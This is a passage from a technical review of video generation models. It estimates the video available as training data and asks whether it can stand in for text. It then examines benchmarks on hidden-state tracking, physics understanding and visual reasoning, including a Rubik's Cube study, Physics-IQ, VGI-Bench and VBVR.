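| *Semantic Delta Tokens for Autoregressive Video Generation* | 96 | 54 |
| Hwang and colleagues, one frame every five seconds | 115 | 65 |
| Tong and colleagues, one frame per second | 256 | 144 |
| Rajasegaran and colleagues, every frame | about 7,700 | 4,300 |
| *Emu3* | 24,576 | 13,800 |

The largest dataset used by Rajasegaran and colleagues has 92,627 hours of instructional videos and, by their count, 2,560 billion tokens. That is a rate of 30 frames per second with 256 tokens per frame, although they trained their models on only every fourth frame.

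The supposed total number of hours on YouTube looks too low. Rajasegaran and colleagues also say that people upload 30,000 hours to the site every hour, which would add 263 million hours in one year, more than that total. Ten years of uploads at that rate would come to 2.6 billion hours, and 1,350 trillion tokens over that many hours would be about 140 tokens per second of video. That is between the rates from Hwang and colleagues and from Tong and colleagues. The estimate is plausible, but so is one ten times larger or smaller.

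A more basic problem is what "equivalent" means. A tokenizer gives the number of visual tokens in a clip, but finding out how much text would teach a model as much requires experiments, and the answer may depend on the skill. A clip of someone tying a knot might teach a model as much about tying knots as pages of text would, but nothing about algebra.

### Repeated frames and the cost of processing them

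Sampling more frames per second produces more tokens, but not much more information. Henighan and colleagues used the same tokenizer for photographs and video frames. From their fitted scaling laws, they estimated that the lowest achievable loss was about 4 nats per token for photographs and about 1 for video. If the first frame of a 16-frame clip is as unpredictable as a photograph, the other 15 can average only about 0.8 nats per token, a fifth as much. The comparison is rough because the photographs and videos came from different collections.

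Rajasegaran and colleagues saw the same repetition in Toto, whose loss was high on the first frame of a clip and lower on the rest. They think this can harm learning, because much of the training is on tokens that are easy to predict. A better tokenizer would represent the available video in fewer tokens with little loss of training value, so a large token count doesn't by itself show that there is a lot to learn from the video.

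Some experiments have stopped benefiting from more video long before using all the available footage. Hwang and colleagues trained a small language model on clips covering about 155,000 hours. Its gains on image and video tests appeared within the first 30% of training, or about 47,000 hours, and then levelled off. Those 47,000 hours are 0.03% of even the low figure for YouTube. A larger model, or one trained at a higher frame rate, might have kept improving, but the amount of available video was not the limit.

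Computation is a more immediate limit. An hour of speech contains about 9,000 words, or 12,000 text tokens. The pictures from the same hour make 921,600 tokens at Tong and colleagues' rate of one frame per second, so training on them takes about 77 times as much computation as training on the transcript. A realistic speed for Nvidia's H100 chip is 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. At that speed, 100,000 chips could train a model of 100 billion parameters in one pass through all 156 million hours in 25 days at one frame per second, or in six and a half years with *Emu3*'s tokenizer. These times leave out the extra computation needed to compare tokens with one another in long sequences.

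Developers must trade the amount of video a model processes against the detail it captures. At one frame per second, a model can process much of YouTube but will miss fast events. It can capture them at full frame rate, but the developer can then process only a small fraction of the footage. Compact codes such as the semantic delta tokens may reduce this trade-off, as long as they keep the details that matter. Robotics researchers study the separate question of how performance changes with the hours of human video, and they measure success at tasks as well as loss.

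### Will video postpone the shortage of text?

Villalobos and colleagues forecast that, if trends continue, developers will train language models on datasets about as large as the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. This could happen slightly earlier if developers train models on more data than is compute-optimal, which Hwang and colleagues say they now do. Villalobos and colleagues say progress could continue through synthetic data, more efficient learning, or transfer from more plentiful kinds of data. Video is an obvious candidate for such transfer, and both Tong and colleagues and Hwang and colleagues give the shortage of text as a reason to train on it.

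If video could fully replace text at the estimated exchange rate, it would add the equivalent of 2.6 times the indexed web, bringing the total supply to 3.6 times the web. Using Tong and colleagues' exponent for text, where data grows as C^0.53, this would support training runs with about 11 times as much computation as the web alone. If the computation in the largest runs grew fourfold each year (an assumed rate), video would delay the data shortage by less than two years. The delay would be about four and a half years if video were worth ten times the estimate, and about four months if it were worth a tenth. Even full substitution therefore delays the shortage by less than the amount of video suggests, because demand for data grows exponentially.

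If video does not substitute for text at all, the forecast does not change. Developers would still have good reasons to train on video, since it could make models better at seeing or at controlling robots, but those models would need just as much text.

The Tencent study is one of the few to measure how far other data can replace text in training, though it used images instead of video. Wu and colleagues calculated how much computation a model trained on text and multimodal data would need to match the text loss of a text-only model. When the multimodal tokens numbered 30% of the text tokens, the model needed 17% more computation in total but about 10% less on text. Across the mixtures they tested, each unit of computation saved on text required two to three units on multimodal data. That is a reasonable trade if text is the scarcer resource. However, the multimodal data included captions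 and whole documents, so some of the saving may have come from their words, which raw video lacks unless someone transcribes the speech.

Developers also want more data for reasons other than lowering the loss on text. Reinforcement learning, for example, requires problems with checkable answers more than new web pages. Video might provide spatial knowledge that text lacks without helping with legal reasoning. If so, training data would run out at different dates for different abilities, and a forecast would have to specify which abilities it covers.

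## Prediction error, physics and hidden states

Scaling laws forecast a model's average prediction error. Someone who wants to use a video model as a simulator needs it to predict the correct outcome, such as whether the cup ends up on the table or on the floor. Average error and correct outcomes don't always improve together, so loss curves alone can't show whether a model meets that need. The clearest evidence of this comes from experiments where a simulator supplies the right answer for every frame.

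### The price of one wrong detail

Suppose a frame shows a Rubik's Cube and one sticker covers 1% of the pixels (the figures here are invented). One model predicts the right colour for every sticker but makes every pixel too dark by 5% of the brightness range, so its mean squared error is 0.05² = 0.0025. A second model predicts every pixel correctly except on that one sticker, which it makes red instead of blue. If the squared error on those pixels is 0.2, its mean squared error is 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002. The second model has the lower loss, although only the first shows the cube in the right state.

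Working with latents instead of pixels doesn't remove the problem, because the loss is still an average over thousands of numbers, and only a few of them depend on the sticker.

### Nine turns of a Rubik's Cube

In *Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error on the same models. They made videos of a 2×2×2 Rubik's Cube, filmed by a fixed camera that shows three faces, or 12 of its 24 stickers. Each video starts with a solved cube and shows nine turns in 3.3 seconds. The model receives the first frame and the list of turns, and must generate the rest of the video. The starting position and the turns fully determine every later position. Turns carry stickers to the hidden faces and later bring them back, so the model must somehow keep track of stickers that are out of view.

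The researchers trained models of seven sizes, from 20 million to one billion parameters, from scratch with flow matching. Each model trained on up to eight million videos, using each only once. For the main test, the models generated videos for 100 new sequences of turns. Software read the colours of the visible stickers after each turn, and a frame counted as right only if all 12 matched. The models worked on latents from an existing encoder, which preserved every sticker colour in the test videos, so the wrong colours came from prediction, not compression.

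The models learned to draw a convincing cube long before they learned to place its colours correctly. One model with 270 million parameters drew a convincing cube after 0.034 PF-days of training, but needed about 17 times as much computation to colour all 12 stickers correctly after four turns.

With about 0.1 PF-days of training, the 70-million-parameter model got 44.6% of frames right, while the billion-parameter model got 0.3%. This is partly because the smaller model can process more than ten times as many videos with the same computation. The largest model reached 83.7% at 3.14 PF-days, so the extra size helped once there was enough computation.

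These averages include the early turns, which are much easier than the late ones. The next table gives results for models that generate one latent frame at a time, after each had trained on five million videos. In the last column, the model was given the true video of the first eight turns and generated only the ninth.

| Parameters | Frames right, average over nine turns | Ninth frame right | Ninth frame right, given the true video so far |
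|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 33.9% | 0% | 5% |
| 30 million | 42.2% | 0% | 9% |
| 70 million | 52.6% | 0% | 22% |
| 120 million | 48.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 270 million | 63.6% | 3% | 38% |
| 550 million | 64.6% | 5% | 45% |
| 1 billion | 71.0% | 10% | 45% |

The largest model was right 71% of the time on average, but only 10% of the time at the end. The usual build-up of mistakes in autoregressive generation explains only part of this drop, because the model still got the ninth frame wrong more than half the time when every earlier frame was correct.

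More training on its own helped less and less. Increasing the number of training videos from five million to eight million raised the 120-million-parameter model's score only from 48.1% to 49.3%.

### Lower loss, worse cubes

After 1.5 million training videos, the billion-parameter model had a lower validation loss than the 70-million-parameter model. But it got only 3.67% of frames right, while the smaller model got 41.00% right.

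The gap also appears between models of the same size. Before the main experiment, Guo and colleagues compared three network shapes with about 95 million parameters each, all trained on the same million videos:

| Network shape | Validation loss (thousandths) | Turns made correctly | Stickers right | Frames right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep and narrow | 2.233 | 17.2% | 25.4% | 3.7% |
| Balanced | 1.883 | 72.4% | 52.0% | 24.3% |
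| Wide and shallow | 1.864 | 90.8% | 78.2% | 37.2% |

The last two differ by 1% in loss but by 26 percentage points in stickers. The loss ranks the three shapes correctly but doesn't predict how much they differ in stickers.

Averaging over the frame is one likely cause, and flow matching is probably another. Flow matching trains the network on mixtures of video and noise. When the mixture is mostly video, the colour of a sticker is visible through the noise, so the network can predict it without using earlier frames. It needs the earlier frames only when noise hides the colour almost completely. With the noise levels that Guo and colleagues used, only about 1.4% of training examples are more than 90% noise. Most of the loss may therefore measure how well the network removes noise from a picture whose content is already visible.

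A third cause is that validation loss for these models is calculated with the correct earlier video as input, while accuracy is measured on videos the models generated on their own.

The result is weaker evidence against scaling than it may seem, because lower loss generally went with higher accuracy within a single training run. The large model did poorly early on but ended up ahead.

The comparison also has a weakness, because Guo and colleagues chose the learning rate and batch size using a 35-million-parameter model and kept them for every size. Yin and colleagues had found that video diffusion is unusually sensitive to these settings. The billion-parameter model might have learned faster with settings of its own, so I would not read much into the size of its early deficit. This weakness doesn't make the loss a good measure, though, because the large model had the better loss even with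 those settings.

### Frame by frame, or all at once

Guo and colleagues also trained bidirectional models, which remove noise from the whole clip at once, as most well-known video generators do. These did badly on the cube. The wide and shallow networks got 37.2% of frames right when generating one latent frame at a time, 25.1% when generating four at a time, and 0.8% when generating the whole clip at once.

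Bidirectional models improved with more training. The curve fitted to their best results implies that they get about 60% of frames right at 3 PF-days. But none of the 265 saved versions the researchers tested got all nine positions right in any of the 100 sequences.

One possible explanation is that an autoregressive model can build each position from a finished picture of the previous one, whereas a bidirectional model starts with every position obscured by noise. The same bidirectional approach worked very well without the pictures, so generating all the positions together doesn't make the puzzle impossible.

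### The same puzzle in symbols

For that test, Guo and colleagues replaced each frame with a list of the colours of the 12 visible stickers. The networks still had to track the hidden stickers. They had about 2.8 million parameters, a seventh as many as the smallest video model, and the sequences were 20 turns long instead of nine.

The bidirectional network got the final position right in 99.86% of 10,000 new sequences, after about 0.0004 PF-days of training. The autoregressive network got 94.01% right after about 0.008 PF-days. The largest video model used nearly 8,000 times as much computation as the bidirectional network and made more mistakes, even though its sequences were shorter.

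So the logic of the cube is easy for a transformer to learn. When the cube is written as symbols, there is almost nothing to learn except the rule, as with a list of sums, and any wrong colour adds directly to the loss. A video model has to learn the same rule along with edges, shading and the motion of turning faces.

Another test added a second view of the cube so that all six faces were visible. An autoregressive model with about 270 million parameters then got 93.4% of frames right, up from 34.7%, even though all 24 stickers now had to match. On the ninth turn, its accuracy rose from 1% to 88%. The extra view also changes the picture the model has to draw, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of seeing every sticker. Still, the result suggests that the model can learn how a turn moves the stickers, and that its main difficulty is with the ones it can't see.

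A separate check of the motion supports this. On the ninth turn, an earlier autoregressive model turned the correct face the correct way in 80.6% of videos, but got all the colours right in only 0.3%.

The researchers then tried teaching a video model about the stickers directly. Before generating each latent frame, the model predicted the colours of all 24 stickers, and it used its predictions for the 12 visible ones as an extra input for the picture. The simulator supplied the true colours during training only. The loss was

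L = L_flow + 0.1 · L_state

where L_flow is the ordinary flow-matching loss and L_state is the cross-entropy of the sticker colours. With the same three million videos, the 20-million-parameter model went from 31.1% to 67.3% of frames right. The ordinary video model needed 550 million parameters and 30 times as much computation to do equally well.

I think this is the study's most useful result. A network of 20 million parameters was big enough to track the cube far better than it did, but ordinary video prediction had not trained it to. *StatePlay* (2026) uses a similar method for video games. It adds a 0.76-billion-parameter network, trained to predict the game's internal state, to a five-billion-parameter video model.

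However, someone has to specify the state. Simulated cubes and games come with a record of it, but YouTube videos don't. LeCun's suggestion of training models to predict quantities known to matter had the same drawback. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their sticker labels may not carry over to other problems, and they hope to find representations of state that a model can learn more generally.

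### Cups and balls

The shell game is a simpler test of hidden states. Someone puts a ball under one of several identical cups, slides the cups around, and asks where the ball is. In *Can video world models track unobserved world states?*, Shin and colleagues (2026) used a version of this game to test video models that receive each action as an input. According to Guo and colleagues, the study focused on sequences longer than those in training and on which mechanisms let a model update its record of a hidden state.

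Longer sequences are a good test because the same rule, that the ball moves with its cup, applies to every swap. There is no reason to expect a model that has only learned typical outcomes of short games to succeed at long ones. Even a model that has learned the rule needs to apply it very reliably. If it follows each swap correctly 98% of the time (an invented figure), it has a 90% chance of getting through five swaps without a mistake, but only a 36% chance of getting through fifty.

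Video prediction also provides little training signal for tracking the ball in a shell game. While the cups are moving, the picture looks the same wherever the ball is, so a model that loses track of it doesn't increase its loss until someone lifts a cup. With three cups, a model that gives each one equal probability then incurs an extra loss of log 3, or 1.1 nats, for the entire game. If a training clip ends before the cups are lifted, it provides no signal about where the ball went.

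Models that answer questions about videos also have trouble with the game, though they are trained differently. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) tested them on artificial videos in which no single frame reveals the ball's position or a complete swap. The models failed unless they wrote out the intermediate positions. *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* (2026) describes a model that doesn't need to write them out. It carries an internal state forward through the video and tracks hidden objects without external tools.

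Both remedies give the model a place to store the ball's current position. They suggest that network design matters here as well as the amount of video, and that a model that only looks back over past frames may have the evidence for the ball's position without having computed it.

*Streaming Visual Memory for Generative World-Action Models* (2026) tested three ways of giving a robot's model a memory. A person covered a block with a cup and swapped two cups once, and the robot had to find the block. In every failure, the robot lifted the cup that now stood where the block had first been hidden.

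### Changes that happen off screen

Large commercial video generators make much the same mistake. If a glass is filling with water when the camera turns away, it should be fuller when the camera turns back. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (2026) introduced STEVO-Bench, a benchmark that blocks the view of a process or turns the camera away from it, then checks whether the process has progressed. According to Papernotes' summary of the paper, the benchmark has 225 tasks, and leading models, including Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro, succeeded on fewer than 10%.

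Lu, Zhu and colleagues tested 23 models with a similar benchmark called WRBench. When an object came back into view, it tended to resume from where it had been when the camera left it. The models often preserved the object but did not update it while it was out of view.

Their results also bear on whether models that produce better-looking video understand events better. *Benchmarking whether video world models remember off-screen change*, the project's web page, reports two measures of consistency while an object is in view and two for after it returns. Across models, the two in-view measures were closely correlated (0.97), as were the two after-return measures (0.94), but the in-view measures only loosely tracked the after-return ones. Giving a model more of the scene it had already seen mostly helped it reproduce what was there before, rather than what should have happened since.

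### Physical laws or familiar cases

An earlier study of physics, *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang et al., 2024), trained diffusion models on simulated videos of simple shapes that moved at a steady speed, collided or flew in an arc. The models were nearly perfect on new videos similar to their training set. Larger models and more data improved results on new combinations of familiar objects, but didn't fix the failures that occurred when speeds or sizes fell outside the training range.

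The mistakes suggested that the models were copying the most similar training case instead of applying a law. Similarity depended most on colour, then size, then speed, and least on shape. A model trained on red balls and blue squares could turn a blue ball into a square, even though colour has no effect on steady motion.

Kang and colleagues' test, PhyWorld, is one of several that use artificial videos. Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2026), in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, object that models trained on natural video may do badly on artificial clips just because the clips look unfamiliar. Their own benchmark, Physics-IQ, first released in 2025, uses real footage of 66 small experiments, each filmed from three angles. In one, a row of dominoes has a rubber duck in the middle, and in another, a kettlebell drops onto a pillow. A model gets up to three seconds of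 video, or a single frame, and has to generate the next five seconds.

Most of the score depends on where movement happens. Software marks the pixels that change in the real video and in the generated one, and divides the overlap by the total area covered by either:

IoU = |real ∩ generated| / |real ∪ generated|

If a ball's real and generated paths each cover 100 pixels and share 50, the result is 50/150, or 33%. Two other measures account for when the movement happens and how much there is, and a fourth is the squared error of the pixels. Motamed and colleagues filmed everything twice and set the scale so that one real take scores 100% as a prediction of the other, because no two rows of dominoes fall in quite the same way.

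The best of the eight systems Motamed and colleagues tested scored 29.5%, and scores were unrelated to how realistic the videos looked. The systems did solve some of the experiments, which the researchers take as a sign that models may be able to learn some physical principles from observation alone.

Some errors on the benchmark are unavoidable for a model that sees a single frame, because one frame doesn't show how fast a ball is rolling. The score also depends more on where things move than on what they are, so a prediction in which a ball turned into a cube halfway along the right path would score only slightly lower.

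Scores have risen only a little since then among models with published results. Wizwand's April 2026 list, *Physical Reasoning on Physics-IQ Single Frame*, has a model called Phantom first with 29.6 and CogVideoX1.5 second with 27.9. Runway Gen 3, which was in the original test, scored 22.8. The list does not include the newest commercial generators.

Small differences on Physics-IQ may not mean much either. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, including two of the benchmark's creators, checked the test and refined 57.6% of its samples in *Physics-IQ Verified* (2026). The rankings of six models on the old and new versions had a correlation (Kendall's tau) of only 0.46, which means that about four of the 15 pairs of models changed order.

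Some results also come from choosing among many attempts. *GEOPHYS* (2026) describes a procedure where a generator makes 16 videos for each experiment and another program picks the most plausible. One of the programs it compares uses the prediction error of V-JEPA 2, which can't generate videos itself. This is a sensible way to get better videos, but a higher score from selection doesn't mean that the generator has learned more physics.

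A newer test from Einsia AI measures how well world models understand physical laws in events such as a ball falling, light hitting a mirror and ice melting around a stone. The highest score was 57, according to 机器之心's *Einsia AI发布世界模型终极大考！直面「物理规律理解」，最高仅57分* (2026), a Chinese news report from October.

### Small tests and large models

Supporters of scaling reasonably reply that the most carefully controlled of these experiments are tiny. Training the largest cube model would take about six days on a single H100 chip, while training GPT-3 in 2020 took over a thousand times as much computation. Language models as small as the cube model couldn't do much either. Generated video has also become far more realistic in a few years, and its physical accuracy might improve too.

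The cube results partly support this reply. Guo and colleagues fitted power laws to the share of frames that their best autoregressive models got wrong. In the middle third of the results, ten times the computation removed about 39% of the errors, but in the final third it removed about 91%. On the later trend, models would get 98% of frames right at about 24 PF-days, a small amount of computation, but on the earlier trend they would need more than 400,000. Guo and colleagues treat both figures as illustrations, not forecasts, which is right given how far apart they are. The curves show no sign of a ceiling.

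I find the argument from realism much weaker, because judging clips by how good they look mostly measures something other than progress. Physics-IQ found no relation between how realistic a model's videos look and how well they follow physics. WRBench found only a loose relation between how a model handles events on screen and how it handles them off screen.

The cube is also artificial, which gave the models trained on it both advantages and disadvantages compared with a commercial video generator. They had unlimited clean data and exact instructions, whereas real footage contains crowds, weather and camera shake that take up model capacity, and it seldom comes with a list of what is about to happen. But a commercial generator has trained on millions of ordinary cases of objects passing behind others and reappearing, and has learned from captions too.

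The cube and the shell game therefore can't show how often a frontier model is right. Researchers have to test the model itself, as STEVO-Bench and the puzzle tests of commercial generators do. Those results go out of date quickly, so a low score for Veo 3, a 2025 model, is weak evidence about a generator released in late 2026.

The reason for distrusting the loss still applies to larger models. A larger model may get the decisive details right sooner, but a developer can't tell from the loss curve when that happens.

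Guo and colleagues trained all their video generators from scratch, so they did not test the most important question for scaling, which is whether general video pretraining teaches a model that things continue to exist and change out of sight. If it does, a large pretrained generator should need far fewer cube videos than an untrained one of the same size. If the pretrained generator needs just as many, it has probably learned how hidden things usually look when they reappear, but not a general way to keep track of them.

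## Perception and reasoning without task training

Wiedemer and colleagues tested Veo 3, a commercial video generator, on dozens of visual tasks without training it for any of them, whereas the Rubik's Cube models learned one puzzle from millions of examples. Later work has strengthened the evidence for perception more than for reasoning.

### How to ask a video model a question

For each test, Wiedemer and colleagues gave Veo 3 a picture as the first frame and a written instruction, and the model generated an eight-second video of 192 frames. To test edge detection, for example, they supplied a photograph and asked for the edges to turn into black outlines while the objects faded away. They used one frame of the video as the answer.

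They first tried 62 tasks, made 12 videos for each, and judged the results themselves. Some examples:

| Task | Videos that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Sharpen a blurred photograph | 100% |
| Outline the edges in a photograph | 92% |
| Fill in a four-by-four Sudoku | 67% |
| Drive a robot to a blue area | 58% |
| Cover each object in its own colour | 33% |
| Lead a mouse through a maze to some cheese | 17% |
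| Pop numbered bubbles in order | 8% |
| Colour a black-and-white photograph | 8% |

Wiedemer and colleagues take any success rate above zero as a sign that the model has the ability, and a rate near 100% as a sign that it is reliable. A rate above zero is weak evidence of ability, because one success in twelve can be luck and most of the rates come from repeated attempts at a single picture. The rate can also depend heavily on what counts as success. When the task was to get a walnut out of an aquarium, 92% of the videos showed someone doing it with a tool, but only 8% showed it done without anything passing through the glass.

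The researchers then compared Veo 3 with Veo 2, which Google had announced five months earlier, on seven tasks. They used larger sets of pictures and usually generated ten videos per picture. This added 17,640 videos, for a total of 18,384.

### The best of ten attempts

Many of the main results count a picture as solved if any of ten videos solves it. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

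P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Counting a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds can make a weak model look strong. In one task, Veo 3 had to line up the animals in a photograph against a white background, and software counted them. Veo 3 produced the right number within ten attempts for up to 93% of the photographs. But each photograph showed between one and nine animals, so a random guess would be right one time in nine, and ten guesses would include the right number for 1 − (8/9)¹⁰ = 69% of the photographs. Veo 2 did about as well as guessing, and Veo 3 did better by up to 24 percentage points.

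Veo 3 solved 78% of five-by-five mazes within ten attempts, and Veo 2 solved 14%. Veo 3's average success rate on a single attempt could be anywhere from 14%, if all the mazes were equally hard, to 78%, if it always solved some mazes and never solved the others. The result is therefore weak evidence of how reliable Veo 3 is on a single attempt. It is better evidence of improvement, because the same reasoning puts Veo 2's rate per attempt between 1.5% and 14%.

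Scoring the best of ten attempts is reasonable for mazes, since a program can check each route and a user could keep one that works. It is harder to justify for segmentation, which means marking out each object in a picture, because choosing the best result requires already knowing the correct outlines. Veo 3's average overlap with the correct outlines was 0.74, where 1 is perfect, but this score uses only the best of the 1,920 frames in ten videos for each picture. The pictures were also easy, with one to three large objects. Google's image editor Nano Banana scored 0.73, and SAM 2, a model built for segmentation, did better than both.

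In edge detection, Veo 3's best of ten attempts scored 0.77, compared with 0.90 for the best specialised system. Some of the edges counted as errors were real, such as the outlines of leaves, but the people who labelled the photographs had not traced them.

### Knowledge of depth that a prompt does not reach

Veo 3 failed at estimating depth. When told to recolour a scene so that more distant areas were darker, it could separate the foreground from the background but do little more. It had probably learned about depth in ways the prompt did not bring out, since other video generators estimate depth very well after some further training.

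*Video Generation Models are General-Purpose Vision Learners* (2026) describes GenCeption, a pretrained video generator that its developers adapted for perception. On a wide range of tasks, it matched or beat leading specialised models, including Depth Anything 3 for depth and SAM 3 for segmentation. One version learned several of the tasks together. For depth, GenCeption was comparable with leading systems that had used between 7 and 500 times as much training data, not counting the video GenCeption had already learned from as a generator. It therefore didn't necessarily need less data overall, but it had learned most of what it needed for depth before anyone trained it on that task.

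The video generator also did better than the largest available V-JEPA model when both were fine-tuned on the same depth data. This counts in favour of generating video in the dispute over what models should predict, although the two models probably also differ in size and pretraining data.

*GenSight* (2026), which describes a model that both generates and interprets robot video, compares GenCeption with a version of Depth Anything 3 on robot scenes, with more mixed results. GenCeption's depth estimates were off by an average of 8.5% of the true distance, compared with 13.2% for Depth Anything 3. GenCeption got the depth roughly right for 90.7% of pixels, and Depth Anything 3 for 81.7%. But their root-mean-square errors were about the same, at 15.9 centimetres for GenCeption and 15.7 for Depth Anything 3. This measure gives most weight to the largest errors, so GenCeption was probably more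 accurate on most pixels but less accurate on a few.

### One maze, frame by frame

Mazes are a better test of reasoning, because solving one usually takes several steps. A small maze might have its start at the top left and its goal at the bottom right, with one corridor running right to a dead end and another running down and then right to the goal. A language model could solve it by writing "down, down, right, right", predicting each move from text that includes the earlier moves. A video model can instead show a red circle moving along the corridor to the goal. Each frame shows how far the circle has got, so the model only has to continue a short movement in the next one.

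Wiedemer and colleagues call this chain-of-frames, after chain-of-thought, the term for a language model's written reasoning steps. Their software tracked the circle through the video and counted an attempt as failed if the circle crossed a wall or the goal moved.

*Demystifying Video Reasoning* (2026) argues that video diffusion models reason across the denoising steps rather than frame by frame, a process it calls chain-of-steps. A typical diffusion model removes noise from the whole clip at once, so in a video that traces a route, it starts on the second half before finishing the first. In the early steps, the blurred video often contains several possible routes. The model then drops all but one, and mostly settles on its answer in the middle steps.

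Results on symmetry also suggest that more visible steps don't always help. Veo 3 had to mirror a pattern from the left half of a grid onto the right, with every cell correct. On random patterns, it succeeded in 68% of single attempts when the prompt asked for an instant reflection, but in only 12% when the prompt asked for the cells to fill in one by one. If frames worked just like written reasoning, one would expect the cell-by-cell prompt to do better, although the two prompts differed in other ways too, and a reflection doesn't need intermediate steps as a maze does.

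Written reasoning also lets a language model notice a mistake and go back. *Demystifying Video Reasoning* reports that video models can correct themselves during denoising, but He, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *VGI-Bench* that they almost never do. They decoded partly denoised videos from four open models and compared the solutions visible at successive stages. A wrong solution became a right one in fewer than 1% of cases at every stage. Between steps 10 and 20 of 40, about 25% of the videos changed from one wrong solution to another, and none changed from wrong to right.

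The two findings are compatible if the model searches before any solution is clear enough to read. It could then weigh several routes in the first few steps and still be unable to revise its choice later. Further training may make later revision possible. *VBVR-Pro* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows a video model trained with reinforcement learning changing a wrong purple answer towards the correct pink at step 6 of 30, whereas the earlier version kept a wrong blue to the end. This single example shows that correction is possible but doesn't establish that it is common.

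### Could a language model have solved the puzzles?

The public version of Veo 3 uses a language model to rewrite prompts, and that model could solve a puzzle and put the solution into the new prompt. Wiedemer and colleagues think this probably happened with the Sudoku.

In a check on other tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that accepts images, could not reliably solve the mazes, the symmetry puzzles or the robot scene from pictures alone, so the rewriter probably did not supply complete solutions. It may still have supplied useful hints, such as the general direction of the goal. The check also covered only a few of the tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro may not be the model that did the rewriting. The direct test would be to give the video model the same prompts without a rewriter.

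An experiment by He and colleagues makes it less likely that the rewriter was mainly responsible for the results. They wrote prompts that described the full solution as explicitly as possible, which is the most a rewriter could do. Some models, especially commercial ones, improved slightly. Even with the solution in the prompt, the models often failed to produce a correct video. So even if a language model solved the maze, the video model would still have much of the problem left to solve.

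The maze test with Gemini is also one of the few direct comparisons between a video generator and a multimodal language model, which takes in pictures and answers in words. When Gemini received the maze as text, with symbols for walls and spaces, it did better than Veo 3 on small mazes but worse on nine-by-nine ones. It generally struggled when it received the maze as a picture. Veo 3 therefore had an advantage in working from the picture, at least over a language model of 2025. The comparison is less useful for judging today's language models, which could transcribe the maze and write a short program to solve it.

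Xu and colleagues compared the contributions of words and pictures within one model. They trained SenseNova-U1, which alternates between written steps and images, on a large set of visual puzzles, and it scored an average of 0.638 out of 1. Removing the written steps while it solved the puzzles lowered the score to 0.533, and removing the intermediate images lowered it to 0.099. The larger drop may overstate the importance of images, because the model had learned to continue from its previous image and may have had nothing to work from without one. A fairer test changed the training instead. The model scored 0.629 when trained with meaningless placeholders in place of the written steps, and 0.527 when trained with only one image per solution. The images still mattered more, but Xu and colleagues had chosen puzzles that suit pictures better than words.

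### Half-finished solutions

The tests of Veo 3 mostly asked whether it could ever do a task. VGI-Bench measures how well current models do across 27 tasks and 810 cases, with realistic pictures such as a toy car in a wooden maze or a bag to pack with suitable objects. The model has to reach the goal without breaking rules on the way. An automatic judge rates completion, C, as 0, 0.5 or 1, and counts the violations xᵢ of each of n rules:

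score = C · (1/n) Σᵢ 1/(1 + xᵢ)

Suppose the car gets halfway through the maze and breaks one of five rules once. C is 0.5 and the rules average (4 + 0.5)/5 = 0.9, so the video scores 0.45, or 45 out of 100. The best model, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0, averaged 51.0. A model could come close to that without ever finishing a task, which is why the share of videos that reach the goal with no violations is more informative:

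| | Average score | Complete, with no violations |
|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 51.0 | 14.0% |
| MiniMax-H3 | 44.4 | 12.1% |
| Kling 3.0 | 44.0 | 9.5% |
| Sora 2 | 36.7 | 6.2% |
| Veo 3.1 | 32.0 | 5.3% |
| Wan 2.2 | 21.6 | 2.3% |
| People | – | 97.1% |

The benchmark somewhat exaggerates the gap between models and people. People could draw a route on the picture or explain their solution aloud, which is easier than producing a flawless video. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with human preferences on only 73% of pairs of videos, and if it wrongly reports even one broken rule, a successful video can count as a failure. The benchmark also includes only tasks where at least one model solved a trial case and at least one failed, so the scores partly depend on how the tasks were chosen. But these factors are unlikely to account for a gap of more than 80 points.

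*ViGoR-Bench* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an "Illusion of Reasoning" in video models. The benchmark has 20 types of task, from sorting rubbish to solving equations, and scores the whole video separately from its last frame. Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro scored about 85 out of 100 for visual quality across the whole video, but their last frames contained the correct solution only 8.4% and 10.1% of the time. Nano Banana Pro, a later version of Google's image editor, succeeded 46.4% of the time.

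Scoring the last frame puts video models at a disadvantage, although "illusion" is a fair word for a smooth video that ends with the wrong answer. Wiedemer and colleagues had noticed that Veo tends to keep animating a scene after finishing the task, so some of the failures may have been correct solutions that the model then altered. Equations also favor a model with strong language skills over one built to generate video.

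Xu and colleagues tested image and video models on 50 kinds of puzzle that they kept out of training. The image model Nano Banana Pro averaged 0.648, and the video model Seedance 2.0 averaged 0.547. Nano Banana Pro was well ahead on finding patterns (0.751 to 0.501), but Seedance was well ahead on tasks that involve moving or rotating things (0.588 to 0.243). So video has an advantage when the solution is a movement, but often has none when it is a single picture.

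### Training on more kinds of puzzle

Wiedemer and colleagues expect training after pretraining to help video models as it helped language models. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) tested this with VBVR, a collection of 150 kinds of puzzle. A program can generate any number of puzzles of each kind, and rules determine the scores. The researchers trained Wan 2.2, an open video generator, on 100 kinds, then tested it on those kinds and on others it had not been trained on.

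The score on unfamiliar kinds rose from 0.329 to 0.545 with 100,000 training examples and to 0.611 with 200,000, but was still 0.610 with 500,000. People scored 0.988. These scores include partial credit. In one puzzle, a video can get nearly two thirds of the points if a dot leaves its starting place and collects a key, even if the dot never reaches the door.

Since more examples of the same puzzles had stopped helping, Xu and colleagues added more kinds of puzzle. Their suite, VBVR-Pro, has 300 kinds, and they trained models on 5,000 examples of each of 250 kinds. This raised the scores of nine image and video generators by an average of 0.401 on familiar kinds and 0.179 on unfamiliar ones. Under the new suite's scoring, Wan 2.2 rose from 0.207 to 0.532 on unfamiliar kinds. The version trained on the original VBVR scored 0.486, so the extra variety helped only a little. Seedance 2.0, an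 ordinary commercial video generator, scored slightly higher than either trained version, so a better general video generator helped about as much on new kinds of puzzle as training on 1.25 million examples.

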